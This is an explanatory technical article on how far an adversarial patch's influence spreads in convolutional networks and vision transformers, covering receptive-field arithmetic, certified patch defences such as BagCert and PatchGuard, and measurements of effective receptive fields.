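# How far an adversarial patch's influence spreads in convolutional networks and vision transformers

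## What an adversarial patch is and how the two kinds of network read an image

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous area of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a classifier misclassify the whole image. The classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the attack on a photograph of a table with a banana on it. VGG16, a convolutional network, classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence. After the researchers laid the patch on the table as a printed sticker, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

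To make such a sticker, Brown and colleagues pasted it into many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the average probability of "toaster". An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can change a small share of an image's pixels in any way but leaves the rest alone. Most earlier work on fooling classifiers studied attacks that can change every pixel, but usually by no more than a small amount ε, so that a person sees no difference. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, regard the patch as the more realistic model of a physical attack, because someone with stickers or paint can alter an object but not the rest of the frame. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based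 Tasks*, say the attack's only limitation is that the patch is visible, and they consider this minor because people seldom check the images such systems receive.

A faint change to the whole image can disturb every intermediate result in the network, but a patch may leave some of them unchanged. A defender who can work out how many are unchanged can use that in designing a defence.

### What the attacker may do

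A threat model states what an attacker can do and know. Write the image as $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, let the mask $p$ be 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's chosen content. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1-p)\odot x + p\odot\delta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, put no restriction on $\delta$ beyond the valid range of pixel values, and let the attacker place the single patch anywhere, even on top of the object. Their attacker is also "white-box": someone who knows the network's structure, its weights and any defence around it. The defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. Any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker, which is an easier goal than forcing one particular class such as "toaster".

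Researchers mostly work with square patches. Chiang and colleagues point out that a guarantee against all squares of a given size also covers every shape that fits inside one, because an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged.

Three collections of labelled images recur in this work:

- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.
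- ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily classified classes.
- CIFAR-10 has ten classes and tiny images of 32 by 32 pixels.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses patch sizes that are common in the field: 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels for ImageNet and ImageNette, and 0.4% and 2.4% for CIFAR-10. On a 224 by 224 image, 2% is a square about 32 pixels wide. On CIFAR-10, 2.4% is 5 by 5 pixels. A square $n$ pixels wide fits into an image $m$ pixels wide in $(m-n+1)^2$ places, so the 32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions on the 224 by 224 image, and each position allows far too many possible contents to test them all.

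### How a convolutional network builds a feature map

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) stress in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that only a few inputs contribute to each output and that the same weights are used at every location. A layer applies many kernels, so its output at each position is a vector of numbers. The grid of these vectors is the layer's feature map, and each vector is a feature. The network applies simple nonlinear functions between convolutions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

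The kernel may also move several positions at a time. If the input is $i$ positions wide, the kernel $k$ wide, the step $s$, and the layer adds $a$ zeros at each edge, the output is

$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2a-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

positions wide. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced, begins with a kernel 7 pixels wide, moving in steps of 2. With three zeros at each edge, a 224-pixel input gives an output 112 positions wide. Four more halvings follow, to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The last feature map therefore has 49 features, each a vector of 2,048 numbers. Five halvings multiply to 32, and this is the map's stride: the distance in pixels between the centres of the image regions that two adjacent features draw on. Those regions, the receptive fields, are far wider than 32 pixels and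 overlap heavily.

ResNet-50 also has skip connections. A block of layers that computes $F(x)$ from its input $x$ passes on

$$y = F(x) + x$$

and so only has to learn a correction to what it received. He and colleagues added them because deeper networks were proving harder to train. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than the 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%); with them, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%. The addition works position by position. A skip connection thus carries a feature deeper into the network but never sideways to another place in the image. In a convolutional network, sideways movement comes from kernels and pooling windows that span more than one position.

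### Local evidence

Two steps turn the final feature map into class scores. Average pooling replaces the $N$ features $h_1,\dots,h_N$ with their mean. A linear classifier then multiplies that mean by a matrix of learned weights $W$ and adds a vector of constants $b$, which gives one score per class:

$$z = W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\right)+b .$$

Multiplying by a matrix and taking a mean can trade places without changing the result, and the mean of $N$ copies of $b$ is $b$. So

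$$z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(W h_i+b\right).$$

Classifying each feature separately and averaging the scores gives exactly the same result as averaging the features first and then classifying. The vector $Wh_i+b$ is the local evidence at position $i$, meaning the class scores the network would give from that feature alone. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used nearly the same decomposition to map which parts of an image support a class. Xiang and colleagues built a defence on this equivalence, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) gives the short proof, including the constants. The equivalence holds for the scores, but not if the network converts each position's scores into probabilities before averaging.

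Averaging can let an attacker change the answer by altering the scores at a single position. Suppose four positions have "banana" scores of 6, 5, 1 and 0 and "toaster" scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The averages are 3 and 0.5, so the answer is "banana". If a patch raises the toaster score at the last position from 1 to 20, the toaster average becomes 5.25 and the answer changes to "toaster", although the other three positions are unchanged. The attacker was limited by the number of positions the patch could influence and the size of the change at each. The aggregation, which is the rule that combines local evidence into one answer, did nothing to limit the attack.

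### How a vision transformer turns an image into tokens

In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with few changes. Their vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 in total. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector called a token. The network adds a learned position vector to each token because nothing else indicates where its square lies in the image. At this stage, an adversarial patch that exactly fills one square, about 0.5% of the image, has changed one of the 196 tokens.

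The network then adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image. The classifier takes only its final value as input, so any information about the image must have reached the class token from the other tokens.

That transfer is the work of self-attention. From each token the network computes three shorter vectors, using three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, and the value of token $j$ is what it then receives. In symbols, with $d$ the length of the queries and keys,

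$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. The exponentials and the division, together the softmax function, turn a row of such products into positive weights that add up to 1. If a token's scaled products with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes the whole operation as

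$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V ,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the products from growing so large that the softmax hardly responds to small changes, which would stall training.

Each layer runs several self-attention operations in parallel, called "heads", and merges their outputs. The Base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After self-attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately, using the same weights for every token. Self-attention and the small network each have a skip connection around them and a rescaling step before them, which also treats each token separately. Only self-attention moves information between tokens.

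Convolution and self-attention both compute weighted sums, but they differ in two ways that matter for patches. A convolution kernel covers a few neighbouring positions, while self-attention covers every token from the first layer on. A kernel's weights also stay fixed after training, while attention weights depend on the tokens of each image. A patch can change some of those tokens, so it can affect the weights as well as the values being summed.

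All this makes local evidence harder to interpret in a transformer. The averaging identity does not apply when the classifier takes only the class token. It still holds for transformers that average their final tokens, but the evidence at a position may come from elsewhere in the image. Karjauv measured this effect by classifying every position separately in several networks trained on ImageNet. In the attention-based Swin and MaxViT, at least one background position gave the labelled class as its top answer in about 90% of images. With the object blanked out, that fell to between 36% and 38%, which suggests that much of the background's evidence had come from the object. For ResNet-50, the figure was 34.5% with the object and 28.7% without it.

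### Attacks that fail and proofs that hold

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no patch in the threat model can change the result. The fooling rate measures how often one particular attack succeeds. To compare two networks, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, collect the $P$ images that both classify correctly and count how many of these, $Q$, each network gets wrong under attack. Each network's fooling rate is its $Q/P$.

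These shares have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 20 of those 80. Clean accuracy is 80%, the fooling rate is 25%, and accuracy under that attack is 60%. Certified accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

Chiang and colleagues describe an upper and a lower bound on the share of images that stay correctly classified under the worst possible patch. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, because an attack tries some patch contents at some positions and a better attack might succeed where it failed. A certificate covers all contents and positions at once and gives a lower bound.

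Chiang and colleagues also showed how loose the upper bound can be. Local Gradient Smoothing, an earlier defence, dampens image areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Against a standard attack with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, ImageNet accuracy with this defence was 78%. When they included the smoothing step in the attacker's calculations, accuracy dropped to 14%. With a 60-pixel patch, it dropped from 71% to 3%. The attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image, so these tests covered only part of the threat model.

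*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defences for networks that locate objects as well as naming them, and found that attacks designed around a defence can still get past many of them. One uncertified method, PAD, held up well, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of optimising an attack through the large segmentation model inside it. That difficulty is likely to hinder attackers, but it does not show that no successful patch exists. Under a single standard attack, PAD and some other uncertified defences kept detection accuracy well above that of the two certified ones. Certification can reduce accuracy, and a certificate covers only its own threat model, so a proof for one patch of a given size does not cover a larger patch or two patches. A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists, since the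 proof method may be too weak to rule one out.

Which of the 49 features or 197 tokens can a patch of known size and position change, and how strongly can it change each one? If it changes some of them, can a network combine the rest so that the final answer provably stays the same?

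## Calculating which features a patch can change

A patch can change a feature only if some chain of calculations leads from the patch's pixels to that feature. The network's kernel sizes, its strides, and the placement of its pooling and attention layers determine which chains exist. A defender can therefore work out which features a patch can change before training the network and without knowing what the patch will look like.

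### The output dependency map

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, define this set formally for BagCert, a classifier they designed so that they could prove its answers safe from patches. Let $f_\theta(x)_{i,j}$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ at position $(i,j)$ for the image $x$. Let $A(x,\delta,l)$ be the same image after an attacker has put the content $\delta$ over the region $l$. The output dependency map is

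$$R(l)=\{(i,j)\;|\;\exists\,x,\theta,\delta:\ f_\theta(A(x,\delta,l))_{i,j}\neq f_\theta(x)_{i,j}\}.$$

A position belongs to $R(l)$ if at least one combination of image, weights and patch content makes the output there differ from the clean one. At every other position, no patch can change the output. Metzen and Yatsura apply the definition to a map of class scores, but it works for any layer. A patch can change local evidence at the same positions as the features, because the network computes the evidence at each position only from the feature there.

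The map can include positions that the patch cannot change in a particular trained network, for example because training set the connecting weights to zero. This overcounting cannot make a proof wrong, but it can make one harder to obtain.

A gradient measures how much a feature changes when a pixel changes slightly. Xiang and colleagues define a feature's receptive field as the pixels for which its gradient is not zero, but gradients from a single photograph can miss part of that field. If the network has replaced a negative number with zero, small changes to the pixels that feed into it have no effect, but a patch could change those pixels enough to make the number positive. Calculating the receptive field from the network's layout is therefore safer.

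### From kernels to receptive fields

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the receptive field from the kernels. Suppose layer $n$ has a kernel $k_n$ wide that moves in steps of $t_n$. Write $r_n$ for the receptive field of its features and $s_n$ for their stride, both in pixels of the input image. Starting from $r_0=s_0=1$, their result amounts to

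$$r_n=r_{n-1}+(k_n-1)\,s_{n-1},\qquad s_n=t_n\,s_{n-1}.$$

A kernel $k_n$ wide combines $k_n$ neighbouring features whose centres lie $s_{n-1}$ pixels apart. The centres of the outermost two are $(k_n-1)s_{n-1}$ pixels apart, and the field grows by that much. A kernel 1 wide adds nothing. A step of 2 adds nothing at its own layer, but it doubles what every later kernel adds. Written as one sum over all $L$ layers, the field is

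$$r=1+\sum_{n=1}^{L}(k_n-1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}t_i .$$

Zeros added at the edges do not appear in the formula, because they shift the field without changing its width.

For example, BagCert's smallest ImageNet version has kernels of width 3 at four depths, with strides of 1, 2, 2 and 1, and kernels of width 1 everywhere else. Its receptive field grows from 3 to 5, 9 and finally 17 pixels, and its overall stride is 4.

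Networks with skip connections have several paths from a pixel to a feature. If all the paths have the same stride and the same centres, the feature's receptive field is the widest field among them. If the strides or centres differ, the size of the receptive field can vary with position. In a small example by Araujo, Norris and Sim, one feature depends on six inputs and its neighbour on five. Some networks use dilated kernels, which leave gaps between the inputs they combine. If a kernel's weights are $\alpha$ positions apart, $\alpha(k-1)+1$ replaces $k$.

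A programmer can check the receptive field arithmetic on a copy of a convolutional network by setting every weight to the same positive number and replacing max pooling with average pooling, which prevents effects from cancelling or disappearing. For an all-positive image, a feature's gradient is then non-zero at exactly the pixels in its receptive field.

### Counting the affected positions

Take one side of the image at a time. The patch covers pixels $a$ to $a+p-1$, and some feature has a receptive field $r$ pixels wide that starts at pixel $u$. The two overlap if the field starts no later than the patch's last pixel and ends no earlier than its first:

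$$u\le a+p-1\quad\text{and}\quad u+r-1\ge a .$$

So $u$ must lie between $a-r+1$ and $a+p-1$, a run of $p+r-1$ whole numbers. Neighbouring fields start $s$ pixels apart, so at most $\lceil (p+r-1)/s\rceil$ of them can start within that run. (The brackets mean rounding up.) A feature map that is $g$ positions wide has no more than $g$ to offer, which gives

$$w=\min\left(\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil,\ g\right)$$

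affected positions per side.

Xiang and colleagues reach the same formula by finding the widest patch that can never touch more than $w$ fields, which is $ws-r+1$ pixels wide. If the fields are 3 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart, a 2-pixel patch can touch only one field, while a 3-pixel patch can span the 1-pixel gap between neighboring fields and touch both.

In an ordinary convolutional network, a rectangular patch reaches a rectangle of positions, so a square patch that reaches $w$ positions per side can change at most $w^2$ features. BagCert's version for CIFAR-10 has a 7-pixel receptive field and a stride of 1. A 5-by-5-pixel patch therefore reaches 5 + 7 − 1 = 11 positions per side, or 121 of 1,024 in total.

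The shape of the patch matters as well as its area. A strip of 24 by 1 pixels has one pixel fewer than the 5 by 5 square but reaches 30 × 7 = 210 positions in the same network. The effect is larger for a classifier that processes the image in full-height vertical bands, each 4 pixels wide. The square touches 8 of those bands, while the strip touches 27, most of them. Metzen and Yatsura found that strips of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels reduced the certified accuracy of a band-based defence to nearly 0%. BagCert kept at least 40% certified accuracy for every shape they tried.

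The formula gives the worst case over all placements. If $s$ does not divide $p+r-1$ evenly, some placements reach one position fewer per side, and a patch at the edge of the image may reach even fewer.

### ResNet-50, stage by stage

ResNet-50 begins with a stem, which consists of a 7-wide convolution and a 3-wide max pooling, each with a stride of 2. The receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the convolution and 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 after the pooling, where the cumulative stride is 4. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block has one 3-wide kernel between two 1-wide kernels, so it widens the field by twice the current cumulative stride. In the original design by He and colleagues, that stride doubles at the first 1-wide kernel of the second, third and fourth stages. The four stages therefore add 3 × 8, 4 × 16, 6 × 32 and 3 × 64 pixels.

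For a patch 32 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224, the counts are:

| After | Stride | Receptive field | Positions per side | Affected per side, at most | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 4 | 11 | 56 | 11 | 4% |
| First stage | 4 | 35 | 56 | 17 | 9% |
| Second stage | 8 | 99 | 28 | 17 | 37% |
| Third stage | 16 | 291 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Fourth stage | 32 | 483 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

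The count is 17 after both the first and second stages, but the map is a quarter as large after the second, so the affected share is four times as large. After the third stage, the uncapped formula gives 21, but there are only 14 positions.

A patch's reach at that depth still depends on its location. From the tenth of the sixteen blocks onward, a patch near the middle of the image can reach every position in the feature map, but one in the top left corner can reach only 12 of the 14 positions along each side by the end of the third stage. From the fifteenth block onward, a 32-pixel patch anywhere in the image can reach the whole map. All 49 features in the final map depend on every pixel.

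These numbers vary between versions of ResNet-50. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50*, TorchVision's version takes the step of 2 in the 3-wide kernel instead of the 1-wide one before it, which improves accuracy. The 3-wide kernel then works on the finer grid and adds half as much to the field. The three affected blocks add 8, 16 and 32 fewer pixels, so the final field is 427 pixels wide instead of 483. The top left feature now does not cover the outermost ten pixels at the right and bottom edges. A 32-pixel patch is wider than that margin, so it still reaches all 49 features.

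### Networks that stay local

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3-wide kernels with 1-wide ones, which limits each final feature to a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The stride is 8 in all three versions. For the 32-pixel patch,

$$\frac{32+9-1}{8}=5,\qquad \frac{32+17-1}{8}=6,\qquad \frac{32+33-1}{8}=8 .$$

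These divisions leave no remainder, so every placement away from the edges reaches exactly that many positions per side.

BagNet-17 has a 26 by 26 grid of final features, and the patch can change 36 of these 676, or about 5%. The grid size follows from the formula for convolution outputs, with the whole network treated as one convolution with a kernel 17 pixels wide, a stride of 8 and no padding: ⌊(224 − 17)/8⌋ + 1 = 26. The same formula gives 27 positions per side for BagNet-9 and 24 for BagNet-33, so the patch can change 25 of 729 features (3%) in BagNet-9 and 64 of 576 (11%) in BagNet-33.

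The patch covers 2% of the image, so it can change at least 2% of the features, even if each feature's receptive field is a single pixel. This share rises quickly as the receptive field widens, because the extra width adds to both the height and the width of the affected square.

Stride has much less effect on the share of positions affected, because a finer grid increases both the number of affected positions and the total. BagCert's ImageNet version has the same 17-pixel receptive field as BagNet-17 but half the stride. The patch affects 12 positions per side, or 144 of 3,136, which is again about 5%.

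BagNet averages the evidence from all positions, so a patch can still change the prediction, even though it doesn't affect most of that evidence.

### A vision transformer, token by token

The counting formula also applies to the first step of a vision transformer. Each token begins as a 16-by-16-pixel square, and neighbouring squares do not overlap, so $r=s=16$. For the 32-pixel patch, (32 + 16 − 1)/16 rounds up to 3 tokens per side, or 9 in total.

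The patch covers only 4 tokens if it lines up with the grid in both directions, and it touches 6 if it lines up in just one. Full alignment is rare, though papers often show it. Of the 37,249 possible patch positions in the image, 169 give 4 tokens, 4,680 give 6 and 32,400 give 9. An attacker who can choose the position can therefore always place the patch so that it touches 9 of the 196 tokens.

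The bound holds only until the first self-attention operation. A token far from the patch keeps its original query, but its output is now a weighted sum over all tokens, including up to nine whose keys and values the patch has altered. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so after one layer the patch can change all 197 tokens, including the class token.

### When reach becomes global

A 32-pixel patch can affect every final-layer feature in both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, although convolutional networks are commonly described as local and transformers as global. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that features in every layer of a transformer can have a receptive field that covers the entire image. The features in ResNet-50's last feature map also have receptive fields that large, so a defender can't find any there that the patch could not have changed.

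Like ResNet-50, other convolutional networks have large receptive fields. Araujo, Norris and Sim calculated final receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG16, 1,027 for the 101-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. They conclude that the field usually covers the whole image in the most recent networks on their list.

VGG16, the network that classified a banana as a toaster in Brown and colleagues' demonstration, falls in between. Its last feature map also has 7 by 7 positions. A 32-pixel patch near the middle of the image can reach all 49, but one in a corner can reach only a 4 by 4 block of 16.

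An adversarial patch can affect every feature in a vision transformer from the first layer. In ResNet-50, this takes ten blocks for a central patch and fifteen for a patch at an arbitrary position. At depths where a transformer has no clean features left, the intermediate maps of a convolutional network therefore still contain some that the patch cannot affect.

The two networks also weight influence differently. In a convolutional network, a distant patch acts through a long chain of kernels with fixed weights. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with an appreciable effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. A transformer can carry the same influence across the image in one step, with a weight that depends partly on the patch. Both networks have the same final reach, so reach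 cannot explain why one is easier to fool, if one is.

A patch's reach stays bounded up to the last feature map only if the network is designed to limit it. BagNet and BagCert do this with small kernels, and transformers can do it with restricted attention.

### Mistakes that void the bound

All these counts assume that each operation before the final aggregation uses only nearby positions. A single operation that also uses distant positions can let every patch affect features at all positions, even if all the kernels are small.

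Pooling over the whole map is the easiest exception to overlook. At the end of a network it does not affect the count, which covers only the features before that point, but some networks also pool inside their blocks. A squeeze-and-excitation block, used in the EfficientNet family, averages each channel over the whole map, computes a scaling factor from the averages and multiplies every position by it. A patch that changes one feature therefore changes an average, which can change every other feature. Adding such a block to BagNet-17 would raise the count from 36 to 676 with the same kernel sizes.

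Normalisation can also spread a patch's influence across the whole image. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 applies after each convolution, rescales every channel with a mean and a variance. At test time, these are stored numbers that do not depend on the image, so the rescaling does not make one position depend on another. During training, the network computes them from the current images, and Araujo, Norris and Sim point out that the receptive field is then the whole input. The bound therefore does not hold if a network is tested in training mode. Instance and group normalisation compute their statistics from the current image at test time as well. In a convolutional network they usually do so over all positions, in which case the bound fails in either mode. It also fails if a preprocessing step adjusts an image's contrast using the image's average brightness.

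If an image is resized before it enters the network, $p$ must be measured in pixels of the resized image. Metzen and Yatsura tested 32-pixel patches on images 224 pixels wide to match earlier work that used 42-pixel patches on images 299 pixels wide. Both patches cover about 2% of the image area, but using $p = 42$ for the 224-pixel image would give the wrong count.

The other problem is that resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 192 pixels per side before passing them to BagNet, and scale the patch in proportion, from 5 pixels to 30. For BagNet-17 this gives 6 affected positions per side, or 36 features. But the enlargement uses bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a 4 by 4 block of old ones. An attacker who alters 5 pixels per side in the original image can therefore alter up to 48 per side in the enlarged one, which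 raises the count to 8 positions per side, or 64 features. The count of 36 is right only if the attacker edits the enlarged image.

Finally, the bound is guaranteed only if the patch is no larger than assumed, and one extra pixel of width can be enough to invalidate it. For BagNet-17 and a patch 32 pixels wide, the formula gives exactly 6 positions per side, or 36 features at risk. At 33 pixels it gives 49/8, which rounds up to 7, and the number of features rises to 49. Adding a second 32-pixel patch to the first would double the count from 36 to 72, and the two groups of 36 could lie at opposite ends of the map.

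## Measuring how strongly a patch affects the features it can change

A feature counts as within a patch's reach even if the patch can change it only in the tenth decimal place. Reach is therefore the right quantity for a proof but a poor guide to how much damage a patch does. A 32-pixel patch reaches all 49 features in ResNet-50's last map, but it influences some far more than others.

### Why influence gathers at the centre

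When a row of pixels passes through two convolutions, each with a kernel 3 wide and a stride of 1, each final feature depends on five pixels. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the feature. The middle pixel has three because it feeds into three intermediate features, and the final feature uses all three. With a third such convolution, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Xiang and colleagues use this kind of count to explain why an attacker gains more control over a feature from the centre of its receptive field than from the edge.

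Luo and colleagues turned the count into a formula. They measure a pixel's influence by the gradient, that is, the partial derivative of the feature with respect to that pixel. If all weights are equal and the network has no nonlinear functions, this derivative is proportional to the number of routes. Scale each kernel's weights to add up to 1, and in one dimension the derivatives become probabilities. Each is the chance that $n$ random steps, one per layer, add up to the distance between the pixel and the centre. A sum of many independent steps is roughly Gaussian, and for $n$ layers with kernels $k$ wide its standard deviation is

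$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

In two dimensions, the influence is the product of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian.

With 30 layers of 3 by 3 kernels, the receptive field extends 30 positions to each side of the centre, making it 61 wide. The standard deviation of the influence is only $\sqrt{30\times 8/12}=\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 positions, so most of the influence comes from a small central region called the effective receptive field. The central 19 by 19 positions make up about 10% of the receptive field's area and carry about 93% of the influence. The central pixel has about 18 trillion times as much influence as a pixel in the middle of one edge.

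Adding layers makes the mismatch worse. With 120 layers, the field extends four times as far, but the standard deviation only doubles. Wider kernels spread the influence more widely within a field of the same size. Two layers with kernels 31 wide also give a field of 61, but with a standard deviation of 12.6 instead of 4.5.

### Where the formula stops holding

No trained network exactly meets the conditions of this derivation, which assumes that every layer uses the same positive weights. Luo and colleagues also cover random weights with a mean of zero, but in that case the formula describes the variance of the derivative. The derivative's typical size is the square root of that variance, so it falls off more slowly, with a width of 6.3 positions in the 30-layer example. Applying the derivation to nonlinear functions also requires assuming that their slopes are independent of the weights.

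The Gaussian is also least accurate far from the centre. At the edge of the 61-wide field, it overstates the true influence by a factor of about 3,000, though both the estimate and the true value are tiny.

In simulations with untrained networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew roughly with the square root of depth, as the formula predicts. Strides and dilated kernels widened the field, while skip connections narrowed it because they add routes with fewer sideways steps.

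Training widens the effective field. In a ResNet that labels every part of a street scene, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, and training increased the effective field's diameter from about 100 pixels to almost 150. The effective field still covered less than a tenth of the receptive field's area. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, found that training VGG11, a small relative of VGG16, on ImageNet made the kernels smoother in every layer except the first. Neighbouring weights became more alike, which brings a trained network closer to the case of equal weights but does not explain why the field widens.

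### Taking the measurement

Since the formula is only a rough guide, the effective field of a real network has to come from measurement. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, give a recipe:

1. Run an image through the trained network and pick a feature, usually the one in the middle of the last feature map.
2. Average the feature's channels into a single number.
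3. Compute the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel, and average over the three colours.
4. Set negative values to zero, so that they can't cancel positive ones in the next step.
5. Repeat this for many images and average the resulting maps.

Taking absolute values in step 4 makes more sense for work on patches, because an attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it. The patch's share of the influence on that feature is the sum of the finished map over the patch's pixels, divided by the map's total.

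Kim and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to such maps for networks from TorchVision. The final features of TorchVision's ResNet-50 have a receptive field of 427 pixels, and the fitted standard deviations were 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. Under this fit, a 32-pixel patch centred 96 pixels below and 96 pixels to the side of a feature's centre has about a tenth of the influence it would have directly over the centre.

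That drop is real, but far smaller than the factor of trillions in the uniform example. Two standard deviations on each side cover about 250 pixels, more than the width of a standard 224-pixel image. So although ResNet-50's effective field is small compared with its receptive field, it is large compared with the images the network usually classifies.

Greater depth did not widen the effective receptive field. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have receptive fields of 971 and 1,451 pixels, but their fitted standard deviations were close to 60, which contradicts the square-root growth that Luo and colleagues derived. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) gives a likely reason, citing earlier research which suggests that ResNets behave like collections of shallower networks because much of the signal passes through the skip connections.

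The maps also showed a fine checkerboard of strong and weak pixels, because a kernel of odd width with a stride of 2 uses some pixels more often than their neighbours. A patch 32 pixels wide covers many of both kinds, so the pattern should have little effect on the patch's total influence.

### Convolutional networks with wide kernels

We can no longer assume that ResNets represent all convolutional networks, because some newer ones use larger kernels. *WBMM* (2026) traces this return to large kernels from 7 by 7 in ConvNeXt to 31 by 31 in RepLKNet, 51 by 51 in SLaK and 101 by 101 in PeLK.

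*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, which introduced RepLKNet, compares effective receptive fields on 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1,024 pixels per side. It measures the smallest central area of the image that contains a given share of the pixels' total influence on the middle feature of the last feature map. If every pixel had equal influence, the area containing half the total would cover half the image.

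| Network | Area holding 50% of the influence | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 13 by 13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 31 by 31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

Influence is nearly equal everywhere in the last network. It has no self-attention, so networks other than transformers can also have a nearly global effective field. The 3.2% for ResNet-101 corresponds to a square about 183 pixels wide, which would fill most of a 224-pixel image.

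*Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) finds that nine blocks with 13 by 13 kernels are enough in the main stage, and recommends 3 by 3 kernels for any further blocks.

The Gaussian shape is also less dependable in these networks. Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, show maps for SLaK and another large-kernel network, UniRepLKNet, in which some pixels far from the centre have more influence than closer ones. Their own design, which combines kernels of size 7, 9 and 11, has a wide field that stays roughly Gaussian. A defender therefore can't estimate a patch's influence in a large-kernel network from its distance alone and has to measure the map.

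A wide effective field does not by itself show that a network is easier to fool with a patch. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that RepLKNet kept far more of its accuracy than ordinary convolutional networks when random squares covering half the image were blanked out. RepLKNet also withstood faint changes to the whole image better than a ResNet and a vision transformer. However, blanking only removes evidence, while an adversarial patch adds false evidence, so the blanking result is a weak guide to how the network handles patches.

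### What a gradient at a clean image leaves out

These maps all describe the effects of small changes to ordinary images. An attacker makes large changes, and treating a gradient map as a limit on a patch's effect can go wrong in three ways.

First, as with receptive fields, the gradient can be zero even when a patch can have a large effect. A feature that computes $\max(0,\,10x-6)$ from a pixel $x$ has a derivative of zero at a clean value of 0.5, but rises from 0 to 4 if the attacker sets the pixel to 1. A deep network contains millions of such thresholds, and a patch can cross many of them at once.

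The recipe also hides extreme values by averaging over channels, colours and images. An attacker needs only one channel that responds strongly in the image under attack.

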